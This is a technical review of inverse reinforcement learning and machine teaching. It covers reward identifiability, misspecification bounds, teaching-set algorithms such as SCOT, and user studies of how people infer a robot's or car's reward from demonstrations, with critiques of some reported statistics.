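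Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and planner. The agent that loves mud and chooses badly is almost as simple as the sensible one, since its description only adds two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are even simpler, such as an agent with no preferences whose planner outputs this policy regardless of the reward, or one that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does in each state.

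Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and the claim that a reasonable account of human biases must be complicated is a conjecture, for which the paper offers evidence from psychology. But the basic result doesn't depend on a measure of simplicity, and it applies to every rule in this section. The observer assumes a perfect planner under the exact rule and a noisy one under the Boltzmann model.

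The same goes for ε, which limits how far someone can fall short of their own goals. This limit is a claim about the person's rationality, and the observer cannot infer it from the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues call their approach model-free because it does not specify how errors arise, but it still assumes such a limit. Armstrong and Mindermann call such claims *normative assumptions*. They note that people must already share some of these assumptions, since they routinely agree about each other's preferences and lapses.

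### What happens when the assumption is wrong

If every observer must assume something about rationality, it matters how much a wrong assumption distorts the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) covers the case of an observer with unlimited data who fits one behavioural model to a demonstrator that follows another. In the paper, the observer's model counts as robust if the inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one, for example in having the same optimal policies.

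They prove that the assumption of optimality is not robust to any error. An observer that assumes optimality treats the actions it sees in each state as the best ones, so if the demonstrator's actions differ at all from the true set of best actions, the observer infers a reward with different optimal policies. The theorem applies to an observer that sees the full policy and takes it to include every optimal action. It does not imply that the resulting loss must be large.

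The noisily rational model does much better on this test. It recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, even if the errors do not follow the exponential formula. That would include an agent that occasionally steps in the mud, but not Alice, who goes to the wrong café every time. If the observer also wants to rank the suboptimal policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about the noise level, such as the value of λ.

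That encouraging result depends on treating two rewards as either equivalent or not. The later paper *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two rewards are, from 0 if they rank all policies alike to 1 if they are opposites. It proves that for noisily rational and causal entropy demonstrators, arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy can correspond to rewards almost 1 apart. This happens because a demonstrator that barely cares about an outcome behaves almost the same whether it slightly likes or slightly dislikes it.

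A slightly wrong discount factor γ can also cause a large error under all three standard models. A shaping bonus cancels out along a trajectory at only one value of γ. An observer who assumes 0.90 cannot detect a bonus that cancels at 0.90, but if the agent's true discount factor is 0.91, that bonus can change which behaviour is best. The bonus can be arbitrarily large, so the error can be large even when the two values are close. Slightly wrong transition probabilities can also cause a large error, through S′-redistribution.

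These are worst cases over every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate point out that a narrower set of candidates may avoid them. The mud example avoids them because no value of w amounts to a shaping bonus. If the true discount factor were 0.99 and the observer assumed 1, the observer would put the lower limit on w from place 1 at 2 instead of about 1.93. But a narrow set protects the observer only if it contains the true reward, and the observer may not be able to tell from the demonstrations if the true reward is missing.

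## Experiments with simulated learners

A computer program can apply the elimination rule without error if it has the right features and a complete list of the available options. Researchers have used such programs to study teaching. One program, the teacher, has the true reward and always behaves optimally, so it only has to choose which demonstrations to give. A second program, the *learner*, infers the reward from them. Researchers call the chosen demonstrations a *teaching set*.

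### Shrinking the volume of surviving weights

Cakmak and Lopes measure the learner's remaining uncertainty by the volume of the surviving weights. They limit every weight to the same range, which confines the weights to a cube, and draw N random points from it. The estimated volume is the share of those points that survive:

$$V(D) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,w_j \in C(D)\,\big]$$

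D is the set of demonstrations so far, and C(D) is the cone of weights that satisfy all the one-step inequalities from those demonstrations. The teacher works out the demonstration the optimal policy would give from each possible start, adds the one that reduces V the most, and repeats until V falls below a chosen threshold.

The experiments used four small navigation tasks. In two of them, an agent crosses a map with two kinds of ground to reach a goal, and the algorithm needed only one demonstration for each. When both kinds of ground carried the same penalty, it started the agent at the furthest point from which the two routes were equally long. When one kind carried a higher penalty, it moved the start to a point where the longer route had only a slightly lower total penalty. The other two tasks had two goals, so one demonstration could not be enough, because an agent that walks to one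 goal may be avoiding the other.

With random starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well in the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many in the others. This learner used a gradient method to settle on a single reward, so good teaching can also help learners that do not keep a list of surviving rewards.

### Why greedy choice works

The algorithm is *greedy*, meaning it picks the best next demonstration without planning further ahead, because searching every possible set of demonstrations would take far too long.

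Suppose a teacher can use any of the four places in the mud example, and the learner's initial candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 6. Place 1 eliminates 0 and 1, place 2 eliminates 5 and 6, place 3 eliminates 0 to 2, and place 4 eliminates 4 to 6. A greedy teacher shows places 3 and 4, which leaves only the true value, 3. Place 1 would eliminate two candidates if shown first, but it eliminates none after place 3.

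This pattern of diminishing returns is called *submodularity*. If f(D) is the number of candidates that D eliminates, then for any set A contained in a larger set B, and any further demonstration x,

$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B)$$

The inequality holds because x eliminates the same candidates whenever the teacher shows it, and B may already have eliminated more of them.

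It follows that k greedy demonstrations eliminate at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number of candidates that the best k would. If the best k would eliminate F candidates, adding all k of them to what the teacher has already shown would bring the total to at least F, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to F. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k times F, which is less than F/e.

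Cakmak and Lopes state this guarantee for the negative of the surviving volume. That cannot be literally right, because it would require the greedy set to leave less volume than the best set. The argument works for the volume removed.

Huang and colleagues use the same reasoning for learners that eliminate candidates, with or without a tolerance. Their teacher maximises the probability of the true reward, which under a uniform prior is 1 divided by the number of surviving candidates, so at each step it chooses the demonstration that eliminates the most. But the guarantee applies to the number of candidates eliminated, not to the probability of the true reward. If the best set of demonstrations eliminated all 999 wrong candidates out of 1,000, a greedy set could meet the guarantee and still leave 367 of them, giving the true reward a probability below 0.3%. The argument does not apply to the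 graded learner, which eliminates no candidates.

### When the volume is misleading

Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum found a flaw in the volume method, which they describe in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two actions, a and b, are equally good in some state, and the teacher demonstrates both. The learner infers that a is at least as good as b and that b is at least as good as a, so

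$$w^\top\big(\mu_\pi^{(s,a)} - \mu_\pi^{(s,b)}\big) = 0$$

If the two actions lead to different feature totals, all the surviving weights now lie on a flat surface. This surface has no volume, so the algorithm measures zero uncertainty and stops, even if the surface contains very different rewards.

For example, suppose the true value of w is 2 and the map also contains sand with an unknown penalty. Both routes at place 1 then have a total penalty of 5. Showing both reveals that the penalty for a mud cell is exactly twice the penalty for a step. This reduces the volume to zero, although it reveals nothing about sand. The greedy rule favours such pairs because no other demonstration can reduce the volume further. In one of Brown and Niekum's grids, the algorithm stopped without showing what to do from the top right corner.

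Random sampling also makes small volumes hard to estimate. With eight weights, knowing only the sign of each one leaves 1/256 of the cube, and a good teaching set leaves much less. Once no sampled point survives, the estimated volume is zero and further demonstrations cannot lower it. Computing the volume exactly would avoid this, but it is NP-hard.

### Covering every boundary

Brown and Niekum propose an algorithm called Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT). It finds the boundaries of the feasible set for the teacher's whole policy, then looks for a few demonstrations that reproduce all of them. It does not measure volume.

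1. Compute the optimal policy and the expected feature totals after each action in each state.
2. Write down Ng and Russell's inequalities for the whole policy.
3. Discard every inequality that follows from the others. To test one, leave it out and use a linear programme to see whether the rest allow any weights that violate it.
4. Follow the policy from each possible start for a fixed number of steps, and list which of the remaining inequalities each trajectory reveals.
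5. Choose the trajectory that reveals the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until the set covers them all.

If the four muddy places are starting points on one map and w can be any number, place 1 shows that w is at least 2 and place 3 shows that it is at least 8/3. Step 3 discards the first limit because it follows from the second. It also discards the upper limit of 4 from place 2, because place 4 gives a lower one of 10/3. The teaching set is again places 3 and 4.

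The algorithm plans only once, in step 1, and never has to run the learner. The rewards left at the end are exactly those that make the teacher's policy optimal. Brown and Niekum conclude that any of these rewards that is not constant leads to a policy with no loss. This is guaranteed only if the reward is not on a boundary, where another action is equally good and the learner might take it.

The experiments compared the two methods on 20 random 9 by 9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The learner used Bayesian IRL, assuming so little noise that its inference came close to the exact rule, and then acted on the most likely reward. Policy loss is the difference in return, under the true reward, between the optimal policy and the learner's policy.

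| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

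The volume method ran for almost three hours and still stopped too early. Ties cannot fully explain this, because the method selected more pairs when it had more samples. In another test, on a 6 by 6 grid with a policy that never showed two actions in the same state, the method also selected too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features.

Learners also did far better with random pairs than with the volume method, apparently because they received about twice as many pairs. The random row is the fairer comparison for SCOT because the number of pairs was about the same. The share of wrong actions was 10.1% after random teaching and 0.7% after SCOT. The loss was small in both cases, so most of the mistakes after random teaching must have had little effect on reward.

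Brown and Niekum also used SCOT as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random 10 by 10 grids, learners that asked about the state where they were least sure of the action ended up no better than learners that asked at random. Learners that asked about the state where a mistake could plausibly lose the most reward came close to SCOT, which is given the true reward function in advance.

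### How small the teaching set is

Brown and Niekum's main theorem is that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the optimal teaching problem if the demonstrations contain no errors. The theorem covers Bayesian IRL, maximum-likelihood IRL and policy matching. With error-free demonstrations, all three methods give zero probability to any reward under which another action would have been better than the demonstrated one, so they become eliminating learners.

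By the submodularity argument, the first k demonstrations that SCOT picks cover at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the inequalities that the best k would cover. Brown and Niekum's appendix applies the same figure to the minimum number of demonstrations, but that does not follow from the argument. Suppose there are six inequalities, and three demonstrations cover {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. A greedy teacher picks the third demonstration first and then needs both of the others, although the first two would have been enough.

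The standard guarantee for the size of a greedy cover is logarithmic. If no demonstration reveals more than m inequalities, the greedy set is at most

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m} \;\le\; 1 + \ln m$$

times as large as the smallest one. Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, give a bound of this kind for a related learner, which keeps every set of weights that reproduces the demonstrated actions but does not infer a reward. One state reveals at most |A| − 1 inequalities, where |A| is the number of actions, and their stated factor is log(|A| − 1). With two actions that would be zero, so the formula needs the extra 1.

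They also prove that finding the smallest teaching set for this learner is NP-hard, though a small set can still teach a lot. In one of their examples, the learner has to pick the diamond with the most edges from six slots, or the rightmost such diamond if there is a tie. Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach this rule.

The logarithmic bound also limits how small a covering set could be in the 9 by 9 grids. If each cell has four actions, as in Brown and Niekum's worked example, one pair gives at most three inequalities, and SCOT's set is at most 1.83 times the size of the smallest set that covers every boundary. That smallest set must then have averaged at least 9.4 pairs. The volume method stopped at an average of 8.45, so in at least some grids no set of the size it chose could have covered every boundary.

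### Teaching across several environments

SCOT works within a single environment, where some ambiguity can remain after any number of demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to a collection of environments. Its algorithm first picks environments that together can reveal every available inequality, then picks the feedback to give in each.

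The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories, a correction or an emergency stop. If the teacher is perfect, each type restricts the reward to one or more half-spaces, each defined by an inequality. In a small grid with a limit of five queries, demonstrations narrowed the feasible set the most, because one demonstration implies many inequalities, while the other types give only one each. With unlimited queries, comparisons did better than demonstrations because they can also rank two suboptimal trajectories.

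Larian and colleagues tested the method on 50 grid environments that shared a reward but had different layouts, and kept ten of them hidden during teaching. In the simpler of two domains, the learner acted without any loss on the hidden environments after every kind of feedback. With the same number of randomly chosen queries, it still had a substantial loss. Random teaching used slightly more environments, 5.2 on average against 4.3 for demonstrations, so the improvement came from the choice of environments and of queries within them.

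### A learner that knows it is being taught

The learners so far do not assume that anyone chose the demonstration. A learner can infer more if it knows that a teacher chose it. Suppose the teacher can use only place 1 or place 2, and shows the agent walking around the mud at place 1. The exact rule leaves the values of w from 2 to 6 equally probable. But if w were 5 or 6, the agent would also have walked around the mud at place 2, which would have eliminated four candidates instead of two. A good teacher would then have chosen the demonstration at place 2, so the learner can treat 5 and 6 as less probable.

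Brown and Niekum build this reasoning into a learner called Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL). It multiplies the usual likelihood by a term for how well the demonstrations would teach the candidate reward R:

$$P(D \mid R) \propto e^{-\lambda\,\text{gap}(D,R)} \prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a \mid s, R)$$

To compute the gap, the learner runs SCOT for R to find what an ideal teacher of R would have shown in the same number of demonstrations. It then compares how closely the real and ideal sets match the boundaries for R, using the angles between them. λ expresses how confident the learner is that the teacher chose the demonstrations well. When λ is zero, BIO-IRL is ordinary Bayesian IRL.

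The simulated task for BIO-IRL was to move a ball from one of 36 positions on a table to one of four bins. Over 50 random rewards, BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than ordinary Bayesian IRL to learn well. This was a best case, because SCOT had chosen the demonstrations and the learner assumed they were chosen that way. If the agent had simply happened to be at place 1, the same reasoning would count against 5 and 6 for no good reason.

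A learner can also benefit from good teaching even if it does not model the demonstrator as a teacher. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that standard IRL algorithms learn better from people who are trying to show a task than from people who are just doing it.

### Simulated drivers

Huang and colleagues tested the exact rule in a continuous world, a simulated three-lane highway with the robot car in the middle lane and one other car. Varying the robot's goal and the other car's position and speed gives 21,216 situations. In two thirds of these, the robot can reach its goal without dealing with the other car. The rest are 3,536 merges, 1,768 cases with the other car ahead and 1,768 with it close behind.

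The learner starts with 1,000 randomly sampled candidates, all equally probable. Applying the rule requires about 21 million optimal trajectories, one for each candidate in each situation. Huang computed them in advance, and choosing a teaching sequence then took less than a minute.

The teacher could show up to ten examples, but for the exact learner it stopped after one. In the situation it chose, the best trajectory for every wrong candidate differed at least slightly from the one the car took, and the exact learner eliminates a candidate for any difference. Almost any change in the weights shifts the speed or steering a little in continuous driving, whereas a learner in a grid often needs several demonstrations because a range of weights can produce the same route.

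The choice of examples made no difference to the exact learner. Huang and colleagues tested it on the sequences they had designed for more lenient learners, which use the threshold and graded rules, and on a sequence of eight random situations. The learner eliminated all the wrong candidates with every sequence. On average, only two or three of eight random situations would involve any interaction between the cars.

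By contrast, each lenient learner learned best from the sequence designed for it, and all of them learned very little from the random one. The sequences designed for learners that confuse physically similar trajectories were the most reliable across learner types.

Huang and colleagues took these results as a sign that the exact rule does not describe how people learn. If it did, a passenger could learn a car's reward function precisely from one well-chosen trip or a handful of ordinary ones, and the choice of trips would hardly matter. They expected people's understanding to depend on the examples they saw. This expectation is reasonable, but a simulation cannot confirm it. The exact learner's success also depended on knowing positions and speeds perfectly.

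Huang's thesis also tested the effect of the teacher misjudging how lenient the learner is. When learners were twice as lenient as the teacher assumed, they learned almost nothing from any sequence. When they were half as lenient as assumed, they did well with most of the designed sequences but still could not learn from the random one, or from the single example that is enough for the exact learner.

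### When the learner has the wrong features

In the experiments above, the learner considers exactly the features that determine the robot's reward. Huang also tested learners that consider a different set of features. In one version, the robot's reward used all five driving features, but the learner ignored either acceleration or turning. At best, it could find the right trade-offs among the remaining four.

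Almost no sequence taught this to the exact learner, because the demonstrations eliminated the correct candidate. Ignoring a feature changed the best trajectory in half of the situations used for teaching. Most of these changes were small, but even a small change was enough to eliminate the correct candidate. The car made a different kind of manoeuvre in only 21% of the situations when the missing feature was acceleration, and 14% when it was turning.

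In the mud example, suppose the agent also loses 1 for every corner it turns, and the learner does not know this. The dry route at place 1 has two corners, so the agent would now lose 7 on it and takes the straight muddy route instead, losing 6. The learner calculates a loss of 5 for the dry route, so it concludes that w is at most 2 and eliminates the true value.

The lenient learners also did much worse when a feature was missing. The sequence designed for a learner with a fixed tolerance for physical distance was the most robust, by a small margin. Huang suggests that real viewers may overlook acceleration too, because they watch the car on a screen and cannot feel it brake.

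Extra features did no such harm. When the robot's reward left out acceleration or turning and the learner considered all five features, teaching worked as well as when the features matched. The correct reward was still among the candidates, with a weight of zero on the extra feature, so a perfect demonstration could not eliminate it. But the scoring accepted any candidate with the right trade-offs among the shared features, whatever weight it gave to the extra one, so a learner could score well and still wrongly infer that the reward depended on turning.

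In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) point out that the volume and set-cover teachers choose all their demonstrations in advance, without feedback from the learner. The teacher doesn't need feedback from a perfect eliminating learner, because it can work out which candidates remain. For a noisily rational learner, the paper introduces a teacher that tests the learner after every five demonstrations and then shows the task where the learner's performance differs most from the teacher's.

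In most of their driving tasks, this interactive teacher was much faster than random teaching. In one task, though, the true reward favoured a carpool lane unless police were present, which the learner's weighted sum of features could not express. The learner made no progress on that task with either teacher, but the interactive teacher kept returning to it and so did worse overall than random teaching. When Kamalaruban and colleagues added squared terms to the learner's reward function, it could represent the preference, and the interactive teacher was again faster.

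## Experiments with people

Huang and colleagues' simulations, which had no human participants, gave reasons to doubt that people follow the exact rule. The researchers then showed people examples of the simulated car's driving and tested whether they could recognise how it would drive in new situations.

### Recognising a car's driving style

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them into six groups. One group saw the single example that the teaching algorithm chose for an exact observer. Each of the other five saw a longer sequence chosen for a different lenient observer. To check attention, the researchers asked everyone at the end to name the car's two possible goals. They excluded the 30 people who answered wrongly, leaving 161.

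People cannot write down a set of reward weights, and they find it hard to drive as someone else would, so the test asked them to recognise the car's behaviour. It used six new situations: two merges, two with a car ahead and two with a car close behind. The car's best manoeuvre differed within each pair, such as merging ahead in one situation and behind in the other. For each situation, participants saw four trajectories, two for each manoeuvre. They picked the one that best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was this rating, made negative if they were wrong.

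Someone who guesses at random with constant confidence c is right a quarter of the time, so their average score is c/4 − 3c/4 = −c/2. Someone who always recognises the right manoeuvre but guesses between its two versions averages zero. At constant confidence, a positive average therefore requires some knowledge of finer details, such as how much room the car leaves.

The group that saw examples chosen for a threshold observer that compares physical positions scored highest, and did significantly better than the exact group (p = 0.025). Most of the groups that saw examples chosen for other lenient models did not do much better than the exact group. Sequences based on physical position tended to produce the best scores and those based on return the worst, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Whether the model eliminated candidates or only downgraded them made no difference.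 Huang and colleagues suggest that people keep a candidate if the driving it predicts looks like what they saw, whatever its return.

### Showing every manoeuvre

Passengers who are never taught still see the car drive, so Huang and colleagues also compared their best teaching sequence with ordinary experience. They recruited another 33 people, kept 28, and showed them the car in eight random situations. The taught group scored higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact group, which had seen one chosen example, seems to have done worse than the group that saw random ones.

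To avoid an unusually good or bad random sequence, the researchers generated 1,000, ranked them by how much they would teach an exact observer, and used the median. This was probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because in the simulations the random sequence was enough for the exact observer to identify the true reward. If that is also true of the median sequence, at least half of the 1,000 must tie for first place, and the ranking cannot show which of the tied sequences would help a person.

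The researchers then looked at which tests people got wrong. People did well on a manoeuvre if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge behind, but never ahead, tended to assume that it always merges behind.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a count of "helpful" examples. For a test where the right answer is to merge ahead, the count is the number of merge-ahead examples the group saw or, if it saw none, minus the number of merge-behind examples. This count correlated strongly with the score (r = 0.83). The correlation is between group averages, which leave out most of the variation between individuals, and the reported p-value is about what 42 points would give, one for each of the six tests in seven groups. The researchers also devised the count after seeing the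 pattern in the same data.

A further study, which recruited 63 people and kept 53, used examples that covered every type of manoeuvre. One group saw a random example of each of the eight types. The other saw the best teaching sequence, plus examples of any types missing from it.

| Comparison of average scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Best lenient sequence against exact sequence | 0.025 |
| Best lenient sequence against random examples | 0.23 |
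| Random examples of every manoeuvre against random examples | 0.159 |
| Best lenient sequence with every manoeuvre against random examples | 0.049 |

Only the combination of a lenient observer model and full coverage beat random examples, and it did so narrowly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct this result for multiple comparisons.

They take the coverage finding as a sign that people do more than infer a reward. That may be right, but reward inference alone can produce a similar effect. In the mud example, suppose an observer has to predict whether the agent will cross the mud at place 2, which it does. Before any demonstration, crossing is optimal under four of the seven candidates, the dry route is optimal under two, and the routes tie under one. If the tie counts as half, the observer gives crossing a probability of about 0.64. After seeing the agent take the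 dry route at place 1, the observer keeps only the values 2 to 6, and the probability of crossing falls to 0.5, so a correct inference from one side of the trade-off has made the prediction on the other side worse.

In the driving experiment, a lenient observer might have had this problem, but an exact observer would not, because every sequence left it with only the true reward. The coverage finding is therefore clearer evidence against exact inference than against reward inference in general.

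### Problems with the comparison

The p-value of 0.025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues compared the exact model with the best of five lenient models. They had predicted that allowing for inexact inference would help, but not which of the five models would do so. Multiplying the p-value by five, a simple and rather strict correction for picking the best of five, gives 0.125.

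The groups also differed in how many examples they saw. The exact group saw only one, which could involve only one kind of situation, so at least four of the six tests were unlike anything its members had seen. The researchers considered this problem and found almost no correlation between the number of examples and the score (r = 0.03). But the groups that saw more examples also saw different ones, so the correlation cannot show how the exact group would have done with more examples. Under the exact model, every example after the first is useless, so a teacher would have no basis for choosing more.

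Two of the paper's statistics appear to be wrong. It reports the effect of coverage as F(1,107) = 1.82, p = .07, but that F value gives a p-value of about .18. A t value of 1.82 would give .07, so the authors may have printed t in place of F. The paper reports the effect of the distance measure as F(2,163) = 2.69. The 163 should be roughly the number of people minus the number of groups, but only 161 people remained, and this analysis should have included even fewer because it should have left out the exact group. Its p-value of .07 would hardly change with fewer people. Huang's thesis repeats both statistics.

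The study measures how well people learn from a sequence, which is only indirect evidence of how they infer. The most effective sequence may have matched people's reasoning, or it may just have included more of the manoeuvres on the test. But the choice of sequence made no difference to the simulated exact observer. The differences between groups therefore suggest that people fell short of exact inference in perceiving the trajectory, ruling out candidates or planning the car's next move.

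### Combining reward inference with memory

In the thesis, Huang tested models of inference more directly, by comparing their predictions with the confidence that people gave to each test trajectory. One set of models predicts behaviour from the inferred reward, using the five lenient observers. Another model relies on memory. Faced with a merge, it recalls earlier merges and expects the car to do something similar. A third, hybrid model requires both kinds of reasoning to agree:

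$$P(\xi' \mid \text{examples}) \propto \min\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[P(\xi' \mid \theta)\big],\; \sum_{i} g_E(E', E_i)\, g_T(\xi', \xi_i)\Big)$$

Here ξ′ is a possible trajectory in the new situation E′, and ξᵢ is the trajectory the person saw in situation Eᵢ. The first term averages the predictions of all candidate rewards, weighted by how probable the observer thinks each is. In the second term, g_E is 1 if the two situations are of the same kind and 0 otherwise, while g_T measures how similar the trajectories are and is 0 if they show different manoeuvres. The thesis sets g_T equal to the physical distance between trajectories, which would favour dissimilar ones. This is presumably a slip, because the thesis describes the opposite in words.

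Suppose a passenger has seen the car merge behind twice and never ahead. Reward inference might still give merging ahead a probability of 0.4 when the gap is large, but memory gives it zero. The hybrid takes the smaller value, so it also gives zero, which reproduces the assumption that the car always does what it did before.

The correlation with people's ratings was 0.34 to 0.40 for the reward-inference models, 0.40 for the memory model, and 0.40 to 0.61 for the hybrids, depending on which lenient observer the hybrid used. The best hybrid accounts for about 37% of the variation in the ratings, compared with at most 16% for reward inference alone. Huang concludes that participants relied on both ways of learning.

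The hybrid has not been tested on new data, since the ratings came from the same studies that revealed the coverage effect. It also depends on manoeuvre categories that Huang defined by hand. The thesis reports correlations for all five lenient observers but not for the exact rule, so it lacks the most direct comparison between that rule and human judgement.

### Predicting a robot's route

Choosing among four trajectories is easier than predicting what a robot will do. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked people to produce the route themselves. Their two online studies used three grid games and had 162 participants. In one game, an agent delivers a package and sometimes goes around mud, which has three times the penalty of a step. Another has two goals with different rewards, and the third has a skateboard that reduces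 the penalty for each move. Participants knew which features mattered but had to infer the weights from demonstrations. Abstract shapes and colours replaced the mud and the skateboard so that people could not rely on prior knowledge of them.

The first study compared demonstrations that carried little, moderate or maximum information for a learner that infers rewards by elimination. Each of its 54 participants saw two or three demonstrations per game and then steered the agent through six new grids. The maximum-information set came from SCOT, the set-cover algorithm. An exact observer who could plan perfectly should have made almost no mistakes after seeing this set.

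People who saw the SCOT demonstrations found the best route 61% of the time, compared with 65% for those given moderate information and 67% for those given little. The difference was not significant (p = 0.30), and with 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The people given the most information tended to rate their demonstrations as less informative. Lee and colleagues suspect they struggled to take it all in at once.

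In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. Some saw demonstrations that became gradually more informative, some saw the same ones in reverse order, and some saw only highly informative ones. Overall performance was nearly identical (p = 0.98). But on the hardest tests, people who had seen only highly informative demonstrations were right 46% of the time, and those who had seen gradually more informative ones were right 34% of the time.

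Accuracy also depended on how the demonstrations looked. The half of participants who saw uncluttered grids that changed little between demonstrations were right 45% of the time on hard tests, compared with 31% for the half who saw cluttered grids that changed a lot. The elimination rule cannot explain this difference, because a mud patch that no sensible route would cross does not change which rewards the rule eliminates. No group averaged more than 50% on the hard tests, although the demonstrations in principle contained all the information an exact observer needed.

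The mathematics of elimination was better at predicting which tests people would find difficult. A person with a rough idea of the weights should get a test right if many different weights lead to the correct route, but needs to know the weights precisely if only a narrow range does. Lee and colleagues sorted the tests this way, and people in the two studies got 89% of the easy tests right, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones. This supports the idea that people infer something like reward weights, though anyone with an approximate sense of the weights would show the same pattern.

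Participants' comments suggest that not everyone was thinking about rewards. One participant described the effort as "memorizing the patterns of each level/stage". Two coders independently classified 47 comments. One coder counted 25 that described inferring a reward, 7 that described imitation and 15 that were unclear, and the other counted 27, 9 and 11. People saw more demonstrations in the second study, and comments about rewards were more common there, making up 68% of the total compared with 32% in the first. The tutorials may have encouraged such comments, because they explained that a route's score depends on a weighting of features.

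### The alternatives people have in mind

Lee and colleagues also question whether people compare a demonstration with the same alternatives as SCOT does. SCOT uses one-step deviations from the robot's policy, and some of the resulting routes look absurd. For example, a robot might avoid mud on the way out and then walk through it on the way back, which no single reward function in the game would produce.

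*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a follow-up that uses more natural alternatives. Suppose a person sees a robot take a two-step detour around one patch of mud. The person learns that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is, and may expect a four-step detour when there are two patches. If the robot surprises them by going through the mud, they learn an upper limit on the penalty. The new algorithm samples reward functions that the person might still believe, predicts the behaviour each implies, and picks the demonstration that eliminates the most.

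*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a study that recruited 216 people and removed four outliers. In theory, both methods would have left an exact observer with the same amount of uncertainty. People were right on 83% of easy tests with the new method and 90% with the old one, but on hard tests they were right 44% of the time with the new method and 37% with the old one. There was no significant effect overall (p = 0.49).

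People also rated the surprising demonstrations as more effortful, watched them more often and took longer on the tests. The paper suggests that the first few demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. An exact observer doesn't have this difficulty, because it can eliminate half its candidates as easily as a single one. Introducing the reward features a few at a time did not help significantly either, perhaps because each game had only three features.

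### Testing people while they learn

A teacher who chooses all the demonstrations in advance cannot tell when a person has misunderstood one. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* argues that an exact-inference model handles such misunderstandings especially poorly. If a person should have learned from a demonstration that crossing mud is at least as bad as taking two extra steps, but then walks through mud to save two steps in a test, the model must reconcile two conflicting constraints.

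The paper replaces elimination with a set of weighted, sampled beliefs. A demonstration leaves the beliefs consistent with it equally plausible and makes the others less plausible the more they conflict with it. Wrong test answers also shift the weights towards rewards that would explain the mistake. If the evidence conflicts too strongly with the current beliefs, the model starts again with new ones.

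The user study compared three ways of teaching the delivery and skateboard games to 204 people, after excluding two others:

- The open-loop group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance.
- The partial group also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct answer if they were wrong.
- The full group received further demonstrations and tests on whatever they had missed, until they got it right.

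The researchers kept the median number of demonstrations and tests the same in all three groups. They measured *regret*, which is how much less reward a person's route earned than the best route. Average regret was 0.42 in the open-loop group, 0.29 in the partial group and 0.24 in the full group. The full method reduced regret by 43% compared with open-loop teaching (p = 0.027). The partial group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard game, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

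This is the largest improvement in any of this team's studies, but it does not show that the new model of human belief is accurate. The full group also had more practice, immediate corrections and repeated explanations, any of which could have helped almost any kind of learner. People in this group predicted the robot more accurately but did not report understanding it any better.

Direct contrast may also help people generalise. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes an online study in which people judged whether an agent had improved after receiving feedback. Some saw the old and new behaviour side by side in situations chosen to bring out the difference, while others saw them in the same situations, in random ones, or in a control condition. The chosen contrasts helped people evaluate the change and generalise the agent's behaviour, and counteracted their tendency to assume that feedback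 always helps. As in the driving study, people learned more when they could see where behaviour changes.

### How people weigh evidence about goals

Psychologists have studied similar inferences in cases where the observed agent is not trying to teach. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, showed people an animated figure moving through a simple maze with several possible goals, and asked them to rate how likely each goal was at different points along the path. The ratings rose and fell gradually as the figure moved, and models that assumed a noisily rational agent predicted them well.

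An exact observer would instead permanently eliminate every goal for which the path so far was not part of a shortest route. If it assumed a fixed goal and the figure doubled back, it could eliminate every goal. People revised their ratings, as though the figure had changed its goal.

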